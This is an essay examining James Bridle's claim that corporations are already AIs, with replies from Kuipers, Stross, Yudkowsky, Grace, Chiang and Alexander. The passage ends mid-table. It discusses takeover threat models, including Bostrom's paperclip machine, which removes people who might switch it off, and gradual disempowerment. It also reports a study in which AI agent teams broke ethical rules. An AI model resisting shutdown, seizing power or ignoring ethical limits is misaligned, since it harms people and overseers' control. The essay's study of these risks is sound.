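# James Bridle's argument that AI mirrors the corporations that build it

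## What Bridle argues

James Bridle is a British writer and artist whose work is about how computers affect politics, everyday life and the natural world. Bridle's *Ways of Being*, published in Britain in April 2022, is mostly about the intelligence of animals, plants and ecosystems, but its introduction contains a short argument about artificial intelligence (AI). Bridle, who uses the pronoun "they", has continued to make this argument in interviews. They argue that a modern corporation is already a kind of AI, that the companies now building AI make it resemble themselves, and that their owners' warnings about AI mainly reflect how those owners see the world.

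The book also retells a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2003 and that is well known among people who study the risks of AI. In it, a very capable machine has only one goal, which is to make paperclips. The machine bears people no malice, but it has reason to get rid of them because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain atoms that could go into paperclips. It eventually turns the whole planet into paperclips and the means of making more.

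In Bridle's version of Bostrom's paperclip story, today's AI needs oil instead of paperclips. The book opens with an oil company using AI to prospect in Epirus, in northern Greece, and according to a profile in the magazine Prospect, Google's work for oil companies was part of what moved Bridle to write it. Bostrom's machine ruins the world because its makers gave it a careless goal and then could not stop it, but a system that finds oil for an oil company does exactly what its owner wants. Bridle's version is therefore about obedient machines and the owners who set their goals, who remain Bridle's focus throughout. It has no bearing on whether a machine could escape its makers.

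### From the corporation to the machine

Bridle, in *Rethinking intelligence*, an extract from the book's introduction, starts from a question that they often hear at conferences: when will "real" AI arrive? The people who ask it mean superintelligence, a system that outperforms the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Bridle likes to answer that it is already here, and that it is corporations. This usually gets an uncertain half-laugh, and so they explain. The explanation can be set out as a series of steps:

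1. An AI is any system with clear goals, sensors, effectors (the parts that act on the world), something like pleasure and pain, the resources to carry out its will, and the legal and social standing to have its needs respected.
2. A modern corporation has all of these.
3. Venture-funded technology companies lead the development of AI, and they build into it their own idea of intelligence, which is profit-seeking and extractive (it takes value from land, people or culture and leaves the costs to others).
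4. Films, novels and news reports repeat this idea until hardly anyone can imagine intelligence differently.
5. People then go on building that kind of intelligence, and come to resemble it themselves.

Bridle concludes that one way to change our relationships with each other and with the planet is to change how we think about intelligence.

In the second step, Bridle matches corporations to AI more fully on some items than on others. In the introduction, Bridle names growth and profitability as the corporation's pleasure, and lawsuits and falls in shareholder value as its pain. On standing, Bridle points out that the law protects corporate speech and recognises corporate personhood, and that trade law, regulation (or the lack of it) and the norms of capitalist society give force to what corporations want. Bridle added to the list in early 2023, in the Green Dreamer podcast interview *James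 Bridle*, where the corporation's senses include its responses to share prices and the prices of goods, and its resources include bank accounts and land. The account of its goals comes from the science fiction writer Charles Stross, whom Bridle quotes in the introduction comparing corporate control to the aftermath of an alien invasion.

Legal standing is an odd requirement for an AI, since the programs people usually call AI have none. Bridle seems to have written the description with the corporation already in mind, which makes the match less impressive.

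The fourth step is a claim about cultural history, which Bridle asserts more than argues for. Stories about machines that turn on their makers are much older than the companies Bridle has in mind. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", dates from 1920. Čapek's robots do come out of a company's factory, though, which Bridle could fairly cite as support. Bridle made a more modest version of the point in another podcast, For The Wild's *James Bridle on Modes of Intelligence*, saying that we were already unable to imagine a society without exponential growth long before anyone applied the same habit of thought to intelligence.

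### Three claims, and how far they depend on each other

Bridle uses the phrase "corporate AI" in two senses. In the introduction, it means the corporation itself, seen as an AI. In *An Ecological Technology*, a conversation with Emmanuel Vaughan-Lee, it means software built on the corporation's model of intelligence, which Bridle calls combative and acquisitive. The argument is persuasive partly because the two senses are easy to confuse. Once we separate them, we can distinguish three claims.

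Bridle argues that a modern corporation already fits the description of an AI, and that AI built by profit-seeking companies takes on their aims and their idea of intelligence. Bridle also argues that fears of AI express the conduct and power of corporations, or are a projection of them. Projection means attributing one's own traits to something else without noticing.

One can reject the likeness claim and keep the other two. Broeckmann (2023), in *Corporate AI*, a post to the mailing list Nettime, objected to the idea of the corporation as a machine. He was replying to a post about the political historian David Runciman, not to Bridle, but the objection applies to both. Broeckmann argued that politics can rewrite the rules under which a corporation acts, whereas no parliament can change the physics and mathematics on which a machine runs, only how people use them. He called conflating the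 two a "dangerous confusion". Even if he is right, a company that is nothing like an AI could still build its own commercial aims into its software.

Conversely, a corporation might be an AI in every respect on Bridle's list without its products taking after it. A company that makes pianos, for example, does not make profit-seeking pianos. Bridle seems willing to deny even this. They told Green Dreamer that an AI raised in the "hothouse" of a large capitalist corporation will see the world as the corporation does, and added that the same is true of pretty much anything we make. If so, the inheritance claim has a weak form and a strong one. Few people would dispute the weak form, that products bear the marks of the circumstances in which they were made. The strong form is that the machine itself will seek profit and care little about consequences, and only this form gives AI a special place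 in the argument. Bridle does call the talk of raising an AI a metaphor, "not necessarily reality".

Bridle's own account of the technology raises a further difficulty. They say that researchers since Alan Turing have tried to model AI on human intelligence but produced something different. Deep learning, the method behind most current AI, in which a many-layered network adjusts to examples, works in ways that people find hard to follow and that do not resemble human thought. Bridle emphasizes this because it shows that there is more than one way of being intelligent. But if the builders wanted a human-like mind and got a strange one, then a builder's idea of intelligence does not determine what gets built. Bridle could reply that a machine may work in ways that surprise its designers while its owners still control how it is used. That seems logically right to me, but it would turn the inheritance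 claim into a claim about use, and "profit-seeking" would then describe the company more than the machine.

### Whose fear, and of what

Bridle writes mainly about why the owners of technology fear AI. In the introduction, Bridle says it is easy to see why the people who run the largest corporations fear becoming obsolete. They are at the top, and an all-powerful entity that did not share their interests would leave them as vulnerable as everyone else. When Vaughan-Lee brought up Elon Musk's remark that AI is "summoning the demon", Bridle answered that the people who make AI, and make fortunes from it, would have the most to lose if it took over. Bridle added that such people "can only imagine other intelligences as being as dominating as they are". Ted Chiang, another science fiction writer, had made a similar argument about Silicon Valley in a 2017 essay.

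The claim that fear of AI is really fear of corporate power goes further than Bridle does. Bridle told Green Dreamer that we are all scared of giant killer robots, and with good reason. In the For The Wild interview, Bridle describes a more general dread and traces it to the complexity and opacity of the systems people depend on and to the helplessness that follows. Corporate ownership is only part of that explanation.

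Bridle also gives two somewhat different accounts of the owners. On Green Dreamer, Bridle says the billionaires are "terrified" because they expect AI to do to them what they have been doing to everyone else. On For The Wild, Bridle says the people who build AI warn the world of robot overlords so that nobody will look at how they make their money, and calls this an extraordinary piece of misdirection. Some executives may be frightened and others may be bluffing, but the two accusations would need different evidence.

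The fear claim also conflicts somewhat with the inheritance claim. If companies are building powerful machines that act with little regard for the consequences, an executive has good reason to fear them, whatever his psychological state. Bridle partly concedes this, telling Green Dreamer that a rival to human intelligence is scary if only large corporations and a couple of governments are building it. They respond that other kinds of intelligence have always surrounded us, and that we can live with them.

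### Octopuses, water computers and not knowing

Bridle made much of this diagnosis in an earlier book, *New Dark Age* (2018), which has a chapter on AI. In a passage quoted in The White Review's *James Bridle's New Dark Age*, Bridle writes that new technologies do more than add to our abilities: they "actively shape and direct them". The reviewer in Rhizome's *Entering the Gray Zone* found the book rightly unsettling but felt it lacked a clear way forward.

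The introduction to *Ways of Being* asks what it would mean to build machines that were more like octopuses, fungi or forests. Bridle's favourite illustration of why we overlook such minds is an experiment with gibbons. For decades, researchers left sticks in the enclosures of various apes, put food out of reach, and watched to see which animals would use the sticks. Gibbons did not, so researchers thought them less intelligent than other apes. But when the sticks were hung from the ceiling, the gibbons, which live in trees and attend to what is above them, immediately used them to fetch the food. Bridle concludes that intelligence depends on an animal's body and its relations with its surroundings, and that our tests had mostly measured how much animals resembled us.

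Bridle then turns to an "ecology of technology", a way of designing machines that considers from the start their connections to the world, including the mines, cables and data centres they depend on. Bridle gave Vaughan-Lee three principles for such machines.

- Decentralisation spreads both the tools and the knowledge of how they work. Bridle's example is open-source software, whose code anyone can read, though they insist that people also need the education to make use of it.
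- Nonbinary machines do without the ones and zeros of digital computing. Bridle likes the MONIAC, a computer the size of a large refrigerator that modelled the British economy with flowing water. Anyone standing in front of it could see how it worked.
- Unknowing means accepting that we cannot fully know or control the world. Bridle distinguishes it from ignorance and describes it as a refusal to project our own forms of thinking onto other things, which is the very fault they find in the executives who fear AI.

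Bridle goes back to Turing to show that computing could have developed differently. Nearly all computers descend from Turing's "automatic machine", which steps through a fixed set of instructions. Turing also mentioned an "oracle machine", which consults something outside itself. Bridle's example is a British lottery computer that drew random numbers from the electrical noise in neon tubes and so, in their phrase, listened to the universe. This is a loose reading, because Turing's oracle was an abstract device for answering questions that no automatic machine can settle, and a neon tube cannot do that. But the lottery computer does illustrate Bridle's more general point about machines that are open to their surroundings.

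In The Spectator's *We must all become Doctor Dolittles and listen to the wisdom of animals* (2022), Stuart Jeffries connects Bridle's book to the anarchist naturalist Pyotr Kropotkin, who found mutual aid throughout nature without denying that nature is also violent. Anyone who looks to nature for a model of intelligence will find predators and parasites as well as bees, and needs some other reason to prefer the bees. This objection does not weaken Bridle's more careful claim that domination is not the only way to be intelligent, but that claim is no guide to what an engineer should build.

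Bridle writes in the introduction that technology embodies the ideas of its time, but that "such tools are turnable to other ends, and so are we". Bridle blames greed, hubris and the belief in human superiority, rather than machines, for our treatment of other living things. Bridle goes on to argue for the personhood of technology, "or perhaps of technology yet to come", and a few pages later suggests that machines are already subjects of a kind. This is hard to reconcile with the For The Wild interview, in which Bridle says AI "really is just a tool".

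### The problem of incentives

Reviewers were mostly favorable and wrote mainly about the animals. Jeffries thought the book was novel in insisting that AI, rightly used, can help us learn from other species, though he found some of this "rather pious". Neither he nor the reviewer in The Nation's *James Bridle’s Dream of a Cybernetic Forest* discussed the comparison between corporations and AI. The New York Times reviewer, in an extract on Book Marks' *Ways of Being* page, called Bridle's portrayal of the Western outlook they attack "overly monolithic and outmoded". The reviewer was heartened, however, by Bridle's faith that new ideas might change our course more fundamentally than policies could.

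That faith is the part of the argument most open to objection. Even if everyone agreed that octopuses and forests are intelligent, investors in AI would still want a return, and oil companies would still pay for help in finding oil. The Nation's reviewer raises a similar objection, asking what would happen if computers were embedded throughout nature while economic relations stayed the same, and whether we might treat the living world even more as an instrument. Bridle knows the problem well. In an essay on children's videos that the For The Wild interviewer read out, Bridle wrote that a company whose business depends on scale cannot protect children properly without shrinking, and that it will see this as a threat to its existence.

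One reply is that incentives rest on ideas. When the same interviewer suggested that AI would speed up the extraction of oil, Bridle objected that without AI there would be "guys out there with chisels", and that the culture that sees the earth as a resource is what has to change. Someone who wants to fence off a field and someone who wants to drill in it, they told Green Dreamer, may both assume that humans alone should decide. This reply has some merit, since laws and markets do depend on what people think the earth is for. But Bridle's objection also weakens their own remedy. If oil companies will drill with whatever tools they have, an AI modelled on a forest would make no difference in their hands. The tools do matter, though, since Bridle admitted in the same answer that powerful computers find deposits that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

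Bridle's better answer is political. Bridle writes in the introduction that part of our relationship with the rest of the living world is care, and "the rest, unfortunately, is politics", meaning debate, decision-making and power. The last part of the book takes up this politics and looks for ways to bring other species into human decisions. Its examples include honeybees, whose scouts dance for rival nest sites until the hive settles on one. The most practical case, described by The Nation's reviewer, is a wildlife crossing at Trappers Point in Wyoming. Planners chose the site after studying satellite tracking data from hundreds of pronghorn antelope, and Bridle regards the animals as having voted with their feet. The crossing is a good example of people using quite ordinary technology for a different purpose.

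Bridle has less to offer on who owns the companies and pays for the machines. They told Vaughan-Lee that any technological problem at sufficient scale is really a political one, and decentralisation would at least take some power from the present owners, if anyone could bring it about. The interviewer in proto.life's *James Bridle on Their Book “Ways of Being”* asked how such ideas could help the people of Epirus, where the oil company had come prospecting. Bridle said they did not have the perfect answer, and that it would take time, political change and a deep change in education.

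## Is a corporation already an artificial intelligence?

A decade before Bridle's book, Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, argued more carefully than Bridle that a modern corporation already fits the description of an AI. He did not require, as Bridle does, that an AI have legal standing. *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (Kuipers, 2012) starts from the definition of an agent in a leading AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig: anything we can view as perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through actuators.

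A large company easily meets the definition. It has goals, makes plans and spends money to carry them out. Kuipers adds that an intelligent agent has to store knowledge and reason with it, and he finds both in a company. Some of the knowledge is in databases and memos, but most is in the minds and skills of the staff. Some of the reasoning follows set business procedures. The rest starts with one person's decision, which colleagues check against the company's goals before anyone acts on it.

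One objection is that a corporation's actions are just the actions of its people. Kuipers answers that Apple fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which could not have happened if Jobs and Apple had been the same agent. (He accepts that a tiny firm is no different from its owners.) The example proves that Apple was not Jobs, but other managers pushed him out, and one could describe the episode as office politics without mentioning an agent called Apple. Kuipers thinks both descriptions are true, much as we can describe a decision either as a person's or as the result of competing signals between neurons.

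Kuipers and Bridle disagree about whether a corporation has feelings. Bridle's AI recognises pleasure and pain, whereas Kuipers doubts that a corporation is conscious in any meaningful sense. On his view, it therefore cannot feel pain, fear or shame, and it has no conscience. Bridle may only mean that a company moves towards some things and away from others, in which case they nearly agree. But the difference affects what we can do about a company that behaves badly, because shame restrains most people where the law does not apply, while a company may treat even legal penalties as a cost of doing business.

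Kuipers also counts charities, unions, governments and churches as agents of the same general kind. *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies* (2025), a blog post, goes further and includes markets and bureaucracies among the "slow AIs", with the administration of the Holocaust as one of its warnings. This breadth is a problem for Bridle, because if a church and a trade union are AIs too, then being an AI has nothing to do with seeking profit, and the likeness cannot explain what is wrong with corporations in particular. A corporation is an artificial agent, but the definition is so broad that little follows from meeting it, since even a thermostat senses and acts. It matters more how capable a company is and whether anyone can stop it.

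### Neighbours or invaders

Kuipers compares corporations to a second intelligent species. He takes seriously the possibility that they will subjugate us, as we have subjugated chickens and dairy cows, but he does not think this is inevitable. He wants corporations to accept responsibilities along with their rights, and to treat people as neighbours rather than as instruments or obstacles.

Much of his case depends on company law. Many people believe that directors must put profit first, and courts have sometimes ruled that way. In 2010 a Delaware court found that the directors of Craigslist had breached their duty to eBay, a shareholder, when they tried to protect the company's culture. Kuipers cites legal scholars who argue that directors may consider staff, customers and the environment if they can justify this by the shareholders' long-term interests. If the scholars are right, directors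 who run a company only for profit have some freedom to run it differently.

Charles Stross was much gloomier in "Invaders from Mars", a blog essay of December 2010. According to *Marx's Theory of Alien Nation* (2010), Stross was trying to explain why so many voters feel powerless. He argued that corporations first gained legal personhood and then captured the democratic process through bribery and subtler kinds of corruption. He described them as hive organisms, with much the same pleasures and pains that Bridle later listed, and concluded with the line about an alien invasion that Bridle quotes.

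The economist Paul Krugman disagreed, in a reply quoted by the blog Futurismic. He blamed the financial crisis on "avaricious individuals exploiting corporate forms to enrich themselves", who often brought down their own companies. His examples included Lehman Brothers, the American bank that failed in 2008. This is a good objection to the picture of a corporation as a hive, since a hive that acts to survive should not let a few of its members loot it. The objection is weaker against the complaint about power, since the corporate form helped executives do so much harm by giving them other people's money and some protection from the consequences.

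Stross returned to the subject in December 2017 in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a keynote to hackers at the Chaos Communication Congress in Leipzig (reported in Boing Boing, 2017). He called corporations "very old, very slow AIs" and asked what their history can teach us about the new, electronic kind. He argued that a company must bring in revenue or die, whatever it makes, and that this hidden goal makes it resemble the machine in the paperclip thought experiment. His main example is the car industry. Together with oil, road building and insurance, it has reshaped cities and laws to suit itself, and road accidents kill about one and a quarter million people a year.

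Stross gives regulation credit for seat belts and crumple zones, but thinks it is failing. Companies capture their regulators, because the people who understand an industry mostly come from it. Regulators are also slow. The European rule requiring websites to warn visitors about cookies took effect in 2011, but he thinks it would have been useful in the mid-1990s. He expects faster technologies to make this worse, and admits he has no answer.

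The talk also contains some evidence against the invasion claim. Stross says that the typical company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, lasted 60 years in the 1950s and now lasts fewer than 20, mainly because companies take one another over. He also concedes that a real company has several aims, including those of whoever runs it, which is close to Krugman's point.

Kuipers and Stross disagree most about whether people can still change the rules. Broeckmann's objection to the likeness claim assumes they can, because it relies on politics being able to rewrite the terms on which a corporation acts. Kuipers hopes they can, but notes that companies now influence the laws that would have to change.

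### How clever a company can be

Bridle offers corporations as an answer to people who ask about superintelligence, but to be superintelligent, a corporation would have to be more than an agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, compared the two ability by ability in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital.

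Companies do best on work that many people can divide among themselves. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had played the board game Go in 2010, it could have done little better than let its strongest player play, and it would still have lost to the world champion. Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a large team of people cooperating over the internet. Yudkowsky thinks that business strategy is more like Go than like designing an airliner, and that companies are often worse at strategy than their own chief executives.

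Hiring more people does not make anyone think faster. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, explains this by distinguishing throughput, the amount of work done in a given time, from latency, the time one piece of work takes. Mailing a disk full of data can move more information per day than a slow internet connection, but the first byte takes days to arrive. Companies similarly get through a great deal of work but react slowly, and Miles thinks this is a large part of why governments can control them.

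Miles also built a simple model of a company that asks everyone for an idea and uses the best one. Suppose the quality of one person's ideas follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so about two thirds of them score between 80 and 120. If *n* people each offer one idea, the expected score of the best is 100 + 20*m*, where *m* is the average of the largest of *n* random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For two people *m* is 0.56, for a hundred it is 2.51, and for a thousand it is 3.24.

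| People offering an idea | Expected score of the best idea |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 |
| 10 | 131 |
| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 165 |
| 7 billion | 228 |

These figures are new calculations from Miles's stated assumptions. He gives lower figures in the video, about 107 for two people and 135 for a thousand, which fit a standard deviation of about 10 better than one of 20. With either value, the gains shrink as the team grows. With a standard deviation of 20, the first hundred people raise the score by 50 points, and the next nine hundred add only 15. For large teams, *m* grows very slowly, roughly as the square root of 2 ln *n*.

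Even so, the model overestimates what companies can do. It assumes that people's ideas are independent, although colleagues tend to have similar training and make similar mistakes. If half the variance in quality were common to the whole team, the best of a hundred ideas would score only about 135. The model also assumes that someone can tell which idea is best. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that a commentator took for a mistake, but the move more or less won the game. Miles points out that a company playing Go would probably have rejected that move even if somebody had suggested it. Companies can sometimes solve this problem by testing ideas, but testing something like a rocket may cause an explosion.

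Yudkowsky adds that companies do little to improve their own thinking. Few have even set up internal prediction markets, in which staff bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts, perhaps because the forecasts embarrass managers. A company cannot redesign its employees' brains, whereas an AI might be able to rewrite its own code.

Employees also limit what a company will do. Yudkowsky accepts that some companies, such as the tobacco firms, have acted psychopathically towards outsiders. But even a tobacco company consists entirely of people who would object to being turned into paperclips. Employees also have their own interests. An executive who had a rival murdered would risk prison, while most of the benefit would go to the company.

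This is a convincing case that companies are not superintelligent, except on certain kinds of task. It is much weaker evidence about whether they are dangerous in the way Bridle has in mind, since the tobacco industry did enormous harm with ordinary human intelligence. Yudkowsky objects that using the analogy to call corporations "the real danger" changes the subject unless one has first shown that superintelligence is harmless or unlikely. Bridle's quip that superintelligence is already here is open to that objection, though a writer can worry about companies without settling what a future machine might do.

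### Why companies have not destroyed us

The same likeness can also serve as a reason to worry less about AI. Katja Grace, a researcher at the project AI Impacts, used it this way in a long list of doubts about the standard argument that AI could end humanity. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets out that argument roughly as follows:

1. If people build AI systems more capable than any human, those systems will probably have goals.
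2. Their goals will probably be disastrous for us, because nobody knows how to specify good ones or how to make a machine adopt them.
3. Such systems would probably take control of the future, either quickly or by gradually gathering power and resources.

Grace then replaces "AI system" with "corporation", and most of the argument still makes sense. Companies have goals that differ from society's, and large companies have more power and resources than any individual. Yet few people expect companies to wipe us out. She concludes that the argument proves too much, because the same reasoning leads to a conclusion we have good grounds to reject.

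Grace anticipates the reply that companies are too human, too stupid or too badly coordinated to destroy the world. If so, she says, the argument about AI should mention these traits and show that AI will be different. That is a fair demand, and Yudkowsky's comparison partly meets it. Grace thinks existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but does not see how anyone could be nearly certain of it.

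The AI researchers Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, answer that companies have no clear route to becoming more powerful than humanity. Each company employs a small fraction of the world's people, and its employees only partly share its goals and find it hard to coordinate. AI has no such limit, they argue, because people will keep building more capable systems until some of them could overpower us. This explains why humanity has survived companies, but it makes the case for alarm depend on predicting how far AI capabilities will advance and whether safety research will keep pace. Jenner and Treutlein also suspect that economic competition could lead to very bad outcomes by itself, but much more slowly.

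Another difficulty with Grace's example is that corporations are not the most powerful organisations people have created, so governments are the first place to look for the dangers of powerful agents. Governments have a worse record than corporations. They have built nuclear arsenals and come close to using them several times, and some have seized enormous power over their own citizens with terrible results. No government has ever ruled everyone, and none has lasted forever, so their record doesn't prove that powerful agents lead to doom either. But governments may be part of the reason companies look fairly safe, since no state would let an oil company keep nuclear weapons. An AI more powerful than every government would have nothing comparable to restrain it.

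### Companies without people

Miles left out companies that use AI because comparing AI with something that contains AI gets complicated. That was a sensible simplification for a short video, but it omits the case that now matters most. Slow reactions, poor coordination and staff who refuse to go along all come from the people inside a company. Stross had already remarked in 2017 that a company keeps each employee only as long as they do the job more efficiently than software. In 2012, Kuipers imagined a financial firm with no workers or shareholders, and thought that companies which see labour purely as an instrument might plausibly aim for this.

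*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) develops this worry into a general theory. It uses "alignment" for the degree to which a system gives people what they want, and applies the word to economies, cultures and states as well as machines. People keep these systems aligned partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But the systems also stay aligned because they cannot run without people. Wages make up about 60 per cent of American national income and consumer spending about 70 per cent, so an economy that failed people would lose its workers and customers.

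If AI can do the work more cheaply, that dependence weakens. A firm that insists on close human oversight will be slower than a rival that does not, and may go out of business. Workers then have less to bargain with and less to spend. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar in government, where officials and soldiers can now refuse an order. The closest existing parallel is the rentier state, which is funded by oil or other non-tax revenue and so has less need to listen to its citizens.

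In the milder outcome, people remain comfortable but lose their say in how the economy develops. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some cannot afford necessities. Either could happen without an AI rebelling or a company plotting, because each system could do exactly what its owner asked while the economy as a whole met people's needs less and less.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments taxed the profits and shared them out, citizens would depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer need their taxes. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing this. Their argument is mostly reasoning about incentives, supported by historical parallels, and they call for measurements that would test it, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

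*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) applies the same worry to public administration. It argues that institutions come to regard human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and remove it. People keep the vote and their formal authority, but decisions pass to automated processes that no longer need human involvement. Deliberation then looks even slower by comparison, and people lose the skills they would need to take the work back.

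Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also offer some experimental evidence of how AI staff would behave. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, they built two simulated businesses, a consultancy and a software team, out of AI agents. Over 12 tasks, the teams met business goals better than single agents did but followed ethical rules less well. The records of their work suggested two causes. An agent that handled a small part of a job tended to lose sight of the ethical limits on the whole, and agents that were behaving well failed to correct those that were not. Human organisations have the same weakness, and a simulated consultancy is very different from a real one. Still, the result weakens the hope that well-trained AI employees will balk as Yudkowsky expects human ones to, because each agent may be decent enough yet never see what its work is for.

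Keeping some people on staff might not be enough either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on how people use chatbots, describes teams of humans and AI whose output no longer reflects the values of people working without AI. If such teams are more productive, they could displace purely human ones, and important work would drift away from human values even though people were still nominally doing it.

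The main objection to these forecasts is that people will fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, complains that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenario, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, which is not how people have usually responded to disruptive technology. Jedlička expects open conflict, some of it before the machines are capable enough to justify it. He compares this to a bank run, in which a sound bank fails because its customers believe it is about to fail.

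Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, and states to use AI to predict and suppress unrest. Jedlička is right that this is only one possible outcome. A backlash could slow the replacement of workers or change the terms on which it happens. But strikes work because employers need workers, and mutinies work because governments need soldiers. To protect people's influence, most of the resistance Jedlička expects will have to come while companies and states still depend on people.

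## Are fears of AI really fears of corporations?

The claim that fears of AI are a projection of how corporations behave owes more to Ted Chiang than to Bridle. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang's 2017 essay for BuzzFeed, starts from Elon Musk's example of an AI given the task of picking strawberries. It keeps redesigning itself to pick more of them, until it destroys civilization and covers the Earth in strawberry fields. Most people find this absurd, and Chiang wondered why so many technologists do not. He suggested that they are used to companies that behave the same way. Every start-up would like to grow exponentially and destroy its competitors until it has a monopoly, which is what the strawberry-picking AI achieves. Chiang argued that Silicon Valley imagines superintelligence as capitalism without restraints, when one could just as well imagine a kindly genie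 or a mathematician who does nothing but prove obscure theorems.

Chiang used to find it odd that such a clever machine never considers whether its plan is a good idea. Psychologists use the word "insight" for the ability to recognise one's own condition, which nearly every adult has. He then realised that corporations are machines without insight. The people who run them presumably have some, but capitalism does not reward them for using it and trains them to accept whatever the market decides. He concluded that technologists had unconsciously made "a devil in their own image".

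Chiang also considered the explanation that Bridle later gave on For The Wild, that talk of robot overlords is a deliberate distraction. He rejected it because, if it were true, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook should have been issuing the loudest warnings, but Zuckerberg was fairly complacent about AI.

Chiang made a broader claim in 2021, in the *Ted Chiang* episode of the podcast The Ezra Klein Show. Klein had asked why so many people worry that superintelligent AI will kill us all. Chiang answered that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism", and that the same is true of most technology. He thought we would worry much less about any new machine if the whole world worked like Denmark, with universal health care and a strong safety net. This is persuasive about unemployment, since a generous welfare state can support people who lose their jobs to a machine. But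 Klein had asked about extinction, and a welfare state cannot do much about a machine that nobody can switch off.

### Owners, workers and capital

Blix and Glimmer (2025), in *Why We Fear AI*, quote Chiang's remark and point out a problem with it. If people fear how capitalism will use technology against them, a billionaire and a dock worker cannot fear the same thing, because the billionaire is usually the one using it. Hollywood writers and American dock workers have gone on strike for limits on AI and automation, and their worries are about pay and jobs. Blix and Glimmer also take the cynical explanation, that frightening stories about AI are a sales pitch, more seriously than Chiang did. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a venture capital conference in 2023 that the bad case for AI was "lights out for all of us", and an investor might well infer that anything so dangerous must be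 very powerful. But this does not explain why the stories also frighten people who aren't selling anything.

Blix and Glimmer give their own explanation in the book's first chapter, *Capital, Will, and Artificial Intelligence*. An oil executive who stops pursuing profit will soon lose the job to someone who does pursue it, so the drive for profit does not really belong to any one person. People find it very hard to imagine a will with nobody behind it, and they have similar trouble reading a chatbot's text without picturing an author. Blix and Glimmer suspect that we merge the two and end up imagining a machine that wants what capital wants. On their reading, the paperclip thought experiment is a story about production for profit whose tellers have mistaken capital for superintelligence.

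Chiang blames the attitudes of technologists, and Bridle blames owners who can't imagine other minds being less domineering than their own. Both accounts suggest that wiser people in charge would help, and Chiang ends by asking companies to rethink how they practise capitalism. Blix and Glimmer's account gives less reason for that hope, since the market would push wiser executives in the same direction.

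Their version of the claim is the most careful, but also the hardest to test. If owners and workers all fear AI, each for reasons of class, then almost any pattern of fear would fit the claim. The paperclip story also doesn't depend on capitalism. A state planning ministry that gave a very capable machine an open-ended production quota would face the same danger.

### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, answered Chiang in January 2018 in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He accepted much of the comparison, agreeing that corporations and future superintelligences might both pursue a single goal and ignore everything else people value. He pointed out that Facebook consists entirely of people who know that users enjoy meaningful friendships offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge.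 This also addresses Chiang's puzzle about insight. A machine could understand that nobody wants a planet of strawberries and still carry on, because strawberries are its goal.

Alexander objected to using the comparison as evidence that AI is safe. Fusion power plants would resemble stars in many ways, but it would be silly to conclude that stars are the real fusion plants and that nobody will ever build one. Chiang thought it ironic that people hoped to give AI good ethics when society had failed to teach any to corporations. If anything, that failure should have made him more worried about AI, because if we cannot get a company full of human beings to care about the public good, it is hard to see why a machine would be easier.

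Alexander says he is very reluctant to diagnose projection in a patient he does not know well. He describes patients who say that their husband hates their children. Amateur therapists decide that the patient is the one who hates the children, and are then shocked to learn that the husband has been abusing them. He also argues that projection is far too easy to find wherever one looks, and illustrates this with a mock proof that physicists believe in black holes because star physicists suck up all the university funding.

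Alexander's last argument is that Silicon Valley's billionaires took up the worry about AI only after Nick Bostrom at Oxford, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking had raised it. Alan Turing raised it earlier still, saying in a 1951 talk that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. Alexander compares Chiang to someone who dismisses global warming because Hollywood celebrities campaign about it and Hollywood has behaved badly.

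Several readers replied under the post that Alexander had missed the point. They said Chiang was criticising capitalism and only used the billionaires' fear of AI to show what is wrong with it. One of them suggested worrying about both. Their reading fits most of the essay, but Chiang was also assessing AI, and Alexander was entitled to answer him on that. Chiang wrote that the sincerity of the doomsayers' fears "doesn't mean they reflect a real threat". Strictly, this only denies that sincere fears must be correct, but he added that the fears reflect technologists' inability to see moderation as a virtue, and that we have no need to worry about Google's DeepMind. He also argued that the methods behind AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, were no use for physical tasks such as scrambling eggs in a stranger's kitchen. In 2021 he argued in The New Yorker that an "intelligence explosion", in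 which programs design ever better versions of themselves, looks less plausible the more one examines it, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*.

### Who is afraid?

What causes a fear and whether it is justified are separate questions. If owners fear AI only because they are projecting, we should stop treating their warnings as evidence, but we would still not know whether AI is dangerous. The claim about causes can be tested, though, because if projection explains the fear, it should be much more common among owners than among everyone else.

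O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in June and July 2024 for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). About 3,700 of them answered a question about their biggest worry, and the team sorted the answers into about 50 categories.

| Greatest worry about AI | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
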